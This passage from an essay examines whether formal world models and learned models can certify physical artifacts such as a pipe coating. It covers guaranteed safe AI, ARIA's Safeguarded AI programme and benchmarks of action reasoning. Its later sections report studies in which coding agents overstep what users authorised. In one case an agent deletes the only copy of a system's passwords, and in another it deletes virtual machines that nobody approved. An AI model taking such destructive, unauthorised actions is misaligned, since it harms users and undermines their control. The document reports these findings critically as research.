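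Programmers can also test their assumptions far more easily than a utility can test a pipe coating. Ma and colleagues wrote axioms about the existing code that a repair relied on, rather than proving everything about it. They ran the real code on many inputs and rejected an axiom after a single counterexample. They also compared the formal version of a repair with the real one on at least 100,000 inputs to check that the two matched. A utility cannot run 100,000 thirty-year trials of a coating before deciding whether to approve it. If the coating does cause harm, the utility cannot send out a correction overnight as a software company can.

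Physical artifacts have an advantage too. One wrong character can crash a program, while slightly less chlorine usually makes water only slightly less safe. Engineers can therefore add a safety margin that covers small errors in the model, including some with unknown causes. A margin on the lead content might allow for a little lead from the joints, but it would not help with a substance that nobody had thought to limit.

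### A guarantee with room for doubt

Dalrymple and colleagues considered the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. Their guaranteed safe AI proposal, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, requires only a world model detailed enough for the specification, not a complete one. Some of the most ambitious models they describe are proven to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. A vocabulary based on physics would not include fridgeons, and it could describe any substance the film might release. But they acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

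Their first answer to the objection is that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a safety property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a step is one day and the coating must be safe for thirty years, or about 10,950 days. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 98.9%. If ε is one in ten thousand, this minimum falls to 33%.

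The calculation is sound, but somebody has to supply ε. The utility can estimate ε from repair records when the risk is a plumber cutting into a pipe. But if the model lacks a law about lead, it is wrong from the first day, and no record shows how likely such an omission is. If experts think there is a 5% chance that an important law is missing, the guarantee cannot justifiably exceed 95%, however long the coating lasts. That figure would still be useful to the utility, but it would come from the experts' judgement, and the proof could not improve it.

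Another technique is to have the model allow a range of behaviour and require a proof that covers all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, whom nobody can model both simply and accurately. The utility's model could allow the demand for water to take any value, so the proof would cover the drop in demand when a factory closes. This works when the model has a term for whatever is uncertain. The model could also allow unknown causes to release any amount of lead, but then no coating could be proved safe.

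Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system capable of great harm must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker for harms that nobody intends. A system can accurately predict whether its coating will stop corrosion using a model that omits the lead joints, because the joints have no bearing on its goal.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would trust an unstated model, but it is less convincing as an argument against trials. A test pipe will release lead whether or not anybody has a theory about acid and old joints, and engineers need a term for lead to measure it, but not a term for the cause. A trial also relies on assumptions, such as that the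 test pipe resembles the others and that the harm will appear in time. These differ from the assumptions behind the proof, so it makes sense for a utility to want both a trial and a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also combine proof with other safeguards. They recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over, and suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. Both measures suit a controller that an operator can switch off. A utility could approve a coating for one street and five years, but withdrawing the coating would mean digging up the street. Other critics worry about the proofs themselves, and *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code.

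Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave the proposal a large practical test in its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so there was less need to pay a special team to develop abilities that ordinary models would soon have. One demonstration the programme now favoured was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids and waterworks.

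By mid-2026 Nora Ammann had taken over as director and Dalrymple had become an adviser. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million and now concentrates its applications on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems in which software controls physical equipment, but let existing projects finish. The team on one of those projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in 2027.

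None of these reasons was a failure of world models of physical systems, so the change of course is not evidence that such models cannot be closed. But the programme's main demonstrations will now come from software, where a model's vocabulary is easiest to fix, and will provide little evidence about pipes. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore paying for tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Such tools could well have prompted someone to ask about the joints.

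### Counting the surprises

A record of past certificates could settle whether a model's vocabulary is sufficient, which no proof can do because the doubt concerns things the model has no words for. Regulators would need to keep every certificate for a physical artifact together with its world model. Whenever an artifact did unexpected harm, an investigator would check whether the model had terms for the harm and its cause. If it nearly always did, and the mistake was a missing law or a wrong number, people can build a sufficient vocabulary in practice and should put their effort into finding laws. If investigators kept having to add terms, Fodor's worry would be justified.

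The record would need to be long. If 300 certified coatings caused no harm that their models lacked the terms to describe, the utility could be 95% confident that the rate of such harm was below 1%. This assumes that the coatings were a fair sample and had been in the ground long enough for harms to appear, which takes decades for many materials.

A quicker test would use materials that were approved and later found to be harmful. Modellers would receive only what experts knew at the time of approval, write a world model, and then learn whether it had a term for the cause of the harm. They must not already know about the harm, which would be hard to ensure for human experts and harder for AI systems trained on accounts of it. The WPA2 model would fail this condition because its modellers knew which attack it had to detect.

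Each result would apply only to artifacts and surroundings like those tested. McIlraith could be right about a power plant's feedwater system and Fodor about a city's water mains. A coating that passed in the feedwater system could then still do harm in the water mains.

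## Whether learned models can supply what nobody wrote down

A hand-written world model contains only what somebody entered, whereas an AI system trained on large amounts of text has learned a great deal about pipes, chlorine and bacteria that nobody entered for the purpose. Views differ on whether such a system can fill in the missing effects and exceptions or is only a quick way to write a longer list.

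An early form of this idea, suggested by 1969, was to attach a probability to every sentence in the formal description. McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a program would eventually need to reason about the probabilities of events, but they objected to giving every sentence a probability. They thought it was unclear how to assign one to sentences about "every" or "some" in a way that matches how strongly people believe them. Suppose that each of a city's 10,000 coated pipes has a 99.9% chance of being safe, independently of the others. The sentence "every coated pipe is safe" then has a probability of about 0.005%, although an engineer might call it nearly true. McCarthy and Hayes also objected that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the probabilities.

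This last objection only partly applies to learned models, because training derives the numbers from data. But a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, starts by learning how likely a sentence is to appear, not how likely it is to be true. It can rate "This coating is safe" as likely because the sentence is common in brochures. Further training on questions with checkable answers narrows the gap between the two likelihoods, but nobody can yet check an answer about what a new coating will do in thirty years.

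McCarthy and Hayes also criticised researchers who equated intelligence with predicting sequences. Someone who correctly predicts the course of a football game predicts that a tiring team will start to fumble, not every movement of the players and the crowd. A machine given raw experience would first have to find such a description, which they considered harder than anything those researchers were prepared to attempt. Language models avoid much of that work because they learn from text, in which people have already described the team as tired. They can therefore supply many facts missing from a specification but written down elsewhere, such as that crews find leaks by listening. No text describes a reaction that nobody has observed, so a model would have to derive it from the chemistry.

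### Birds that refuse fish

Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, showed how a program can reason with knowledge that is in its data but that nobody has written as a formula. In the paper's example, all the birds in an aviary fly except the penguins, and penguins eat fish. If we see at feeding time that most of the birds refuse fish, we can conclude that most of them can fly, even though we have not seen any fly and had no written rule for how many eat fish.

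This conclusion is true of most birds but not all, so Juba uses a weaker standard than truth in every case. Let D be the distribution that cases come from, such as birds picked at random from the aviary. A formula R is (1 − ε)-valid if, for a case x drawn from D,

Pr(R is true of x) ≥ 1 − ε

The PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard comes from Leslie Valiant's work on machine learning. It avoids the objection about "every" because the number measures how often a formula holds rather than how strongly anyone believes it.

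Ordinary proofs still work under this standard, but their errors can add up. If k premises have error rates of at most ε₁, …, εₖ, anything that follows from them is true in at least this share of cases:

1 − (ε₁ + … + εₖ)

If each of the 45 formulas in the water utility's model held in 99.9% of cases, a certificate that used them all would guarantee its conclusion in at least 95.5% of cases. Juba proved that no better general guarantee is possible without knowing more about D, provided that no premise follows from the others.

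Juba applied the idea to the frame and qualification problems. Reiter's successor state axioms describe a toy domain at best, because nobody can state all the ways something real might change or fail to change. In the real world, the axioms may still be (1 − ε)-valid for some small ε. Plans based on them will then usually work, but will sometimes fail for reasons nobody anticipated. Juba acknowledged that researchers who used probabilities in planning had already taken this view.

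Juba's method learns from examples without writing down what it learns. The program receives background rules, a conclusion to test and a set of examples in which some facts may be hidden. For each example, it substitutes the known facts into the rules and the conclusion, then searches for a short proof of what remains. It accepts the conclusion if the search fails for at most a fraction ε of the examples. For a bird that refused fish, the proof is that the bird is not a penguin and therefore flies. The program never generates the rule "birds here do not eat fish", which would be false of the penguins.

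For a margin of error γ and a probability δ of a wrong answer, the number of examples needed is

m = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

With ε = 2%, γ = 1% and δ = 1%, the program needs about 23,000 examples. With that many, it has at most a 1% chance of accepting a conclusion that fails in 3% of cases or more, provided the background rules are true.

Suppose a utility has written the rule that bacteria grow only in standing water, and its maintenance records show moving water in 99% of its pipes. A program using this method would conclude that almost all the pipes are free of growth, though nobody had written a rule about how often water stands. But the guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples. The records describe uncoated pipes, so the guarantee no longer applies once a crew adds the coating, which narrows the pipes and slows the water. The method also cannot learn about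 a property that appears in neither the rules nor the records, such as the sound of the water.

### No list to search

A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, not in a list of sentences, so it doesn't fail as Dennett's robots did, by working through a list while the bomb ticked. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the argument that the frame problem arises in neural networks too.

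Searching quickly and determining what is relevant are separate problems. A network can process a question about a coating quickly, but it still has to use the right knowledge in its answer. Training means that it usually does so in cases like those in the training data, but nobody can be sure that it will in an unfamiliar case. A network asked how crews find leaks may correctly answer that they listen for them, yet leave out sound when asked what a coating might affect.

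The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, which is how to justify some inferences about the future and not others. The encyclopedia calls this view highly controversial. But it describes learned models well, because their answers about a new material are reliable only if that material resembles earlier ones in the respects that matter. Researchers can measure how often a model uses the right knowledge in its answers.

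### Seven right answers out of thirty-eight

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on eight small artificial worlds from planning competitions, including one where a robot carries balls in its grippers and one where blocks stand on top of each other. A model read an English description of the world and a sequence of up to 19 actions, then answered questions about what was true afterwards or which actions were possible. An answer set solver, the type of program that had revived Reiter's frame default, computed the correct answers. Of the 3,498 questions, 2,195 were true-or-false and the rest required a free answer, such as a list of everything true of an object.

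GPT-4o correctly answered 76% to 83% of the free-answer questions about what an action changes. But as the action sequences grew longer, GPT-4o and two Llama models got worse at questions about properties that no action can change, such as whether two places are connected. A program with the no-change default would have kept these properties automatically. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked them because no action's description mentions them.

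Handa and colleagues then added indirect effects. A block is "clear" if nothing stands on it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can therefore make the lower block stable, although the description of lifting does not mention stability. Some chains of indirect effects had four levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Number of actions | GPT-4o, free answer | o1-preview, free answer | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
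|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 81 | 86 |
| 10 | 0 | 23 | 57 | 79 |
| 19 | 0 | 8 | 57 | 71 |

Overall, o1-preview got 18.4% of the free answers right, which works out to 7 of 38, so the samples are small. GPT-4o often failed to mention the new properties. Handa and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original worlds and that it relied on memorized effects. o1-preview identified most of the indirect effects but often left some out of its final answer.

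Someone reviewing a coating could ask a model a true-or-false question, such as whether the coating affects chlorine, or ask it to list everything the coating affects. Guessing explains part of the difference in scores, since random answers would get half the true-or-false questions right. But a harm specification needs the full list, which was the harder task.

These scores come from 2024 models, and current models are far more capable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models answered two open questions about black holes, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and produced complete designs for three electronic devices that worked. A model that can do this can probably follow four levels of stated rules about blocks and derive some effects that nobody has written about.

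But even a perfect score on the benchmark would not answer the utility's main question, because the description contained every law the models needed, and a solver with no training had already derived the answers. The electronic devices are better evidence that a model can deal with real materials, but a device can work and still have effects that nobody tested for.

### The only copy of the passwords

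Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs on a user's computer, provide evidence about whether models respect limits that nobody has written down. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these agents harmless requests and recorded whether they did more than the user had authorised. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

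Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. Without the paragraph, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 15.8% of runs and GLM-4.6 in 17.1%. With it, the rates fell to 3.9% and 0%. Both models therefore stayed within unwritten limits in more than four out of five runs, but writing the limits down prevented most of the violations. These scenarios were especially sensitive to the paragraph, and its effect on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios.

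The software around the model made a larger difference. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. Although the test concerned unwritten limits, Qu and colleagues had to list the violations beforehand because the scoring program could detect only those on the list.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2025 on about 7,400 tasks. When asked to fill in a missing piece of a program, GPT-5 altered the user's description of that piece in 50.5% of cases with one agent and 59.3% with another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%. Do, Nguyen and colleagues attribute such failures to how agents use their tools rather than to missing knowledge. Guidelines and purpose-built tools cut the failures by 52% for one agent and 32% for another.

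If they are right, an agent may delete a file it would have identified as valuable if asked. The tests would then be strong evidence against letting an AI system choose a coating without written limits, but weaker evidence against asking it to help write those limits.

OpenAI reported similar behaviour in GPT-5.6, which went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from OpenAI's records in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their workspaces. OpenAI had noted that the model could assume an action was permitted unless it was explicitly prohibited. That is the completeness assumption applied to prohibitions, since it treats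 the written ones as the full list.

OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Current models thus stay within most unwritten limits most of the time, which is impressive for an assistant but well short of the guarantee expected from a certificate.

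### One hundred harms, eighty found

A learned model can still help a great deal with a harm specification, because the hard part is often thinking to look up two things together, as with the bananas and mandolins. Models can propose thousands of such combinations for a coating, and chemists can check the plausible ones. If such a list had included the reaction between the disinfectant and the film, someone might have tested it before the city's pipes released any lead.

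High accuracy on typical questions is a poor measure of how many harms such a list would miss. Suppose a coating has 1,000 conceivable effects and 10 of them are harmful. A model that called every effect harmless would be right 99% of the time and miss every harm. Establishing that a harm is rare also takes many examples. To be 99% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one pipe in a million, the utility would need to observe about 4.6 million coated pipes without a case.

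The utility could try to estimate how many harms are missing by comparing lists from two models. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one model lists 60 real harms and another lists 50, with 30 on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The models have found 80 between them, so about 20 are missing. But the method assumes the two lists are independent. Models trained on much the same text tend to miss the same harms, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. A harm that no text hints at may be missing from every list, however many models the utility asks.

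Defenders of learned models can reply that human review is incomplete too. Engineers have always approved materials without a complete list of harms, and McDermott pointed out that people miss consequences even when they have all the information they need. On this view, the fair comparison is between review with a model's help and review without it. This is a persuasive case for using models, provided that engineers keep looking for harms themselves. But it doesn't justify a certificate that covers unlisted harms, since neither kind of review can support one. Models may also make mistakes more alike, because a thousand utilities might all consult the same model, whereas their engineers have different blind spots.

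### Hiding the harm

Researchers could measure how much a model adds by adapting the test of world models on materials that later proved harmful. For each of, say, 100 designs, they would give the model the documents available when experts approved the design and have it list the 50 most serious harms it predicts. They would then count how often the list included the harm that actually occurred. They would have to limit the list's length because a long enough list would include almost any harm. Human experts would do the same task with the same documents for comparison.

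Researchers could make sure the model had not read about the harms by training it only on text from before anyone discovered them, or by testing it on failures that companies recorded but never published. If the model named the harm in 90 of the 100 designs, its true success rate on similar designs would probably lie between 83% and 94%. The most informative test would compare its results on familiar and unfamiliar materials. If the model did equally well on both, and found harms that the experts missed, it would be supplying knowledge that nobody had written down. A sharp drop on unfamiliar materials would suggest it was mostly recalling old cases. Either way, the score would cover only harms that somebody eventually discovered.
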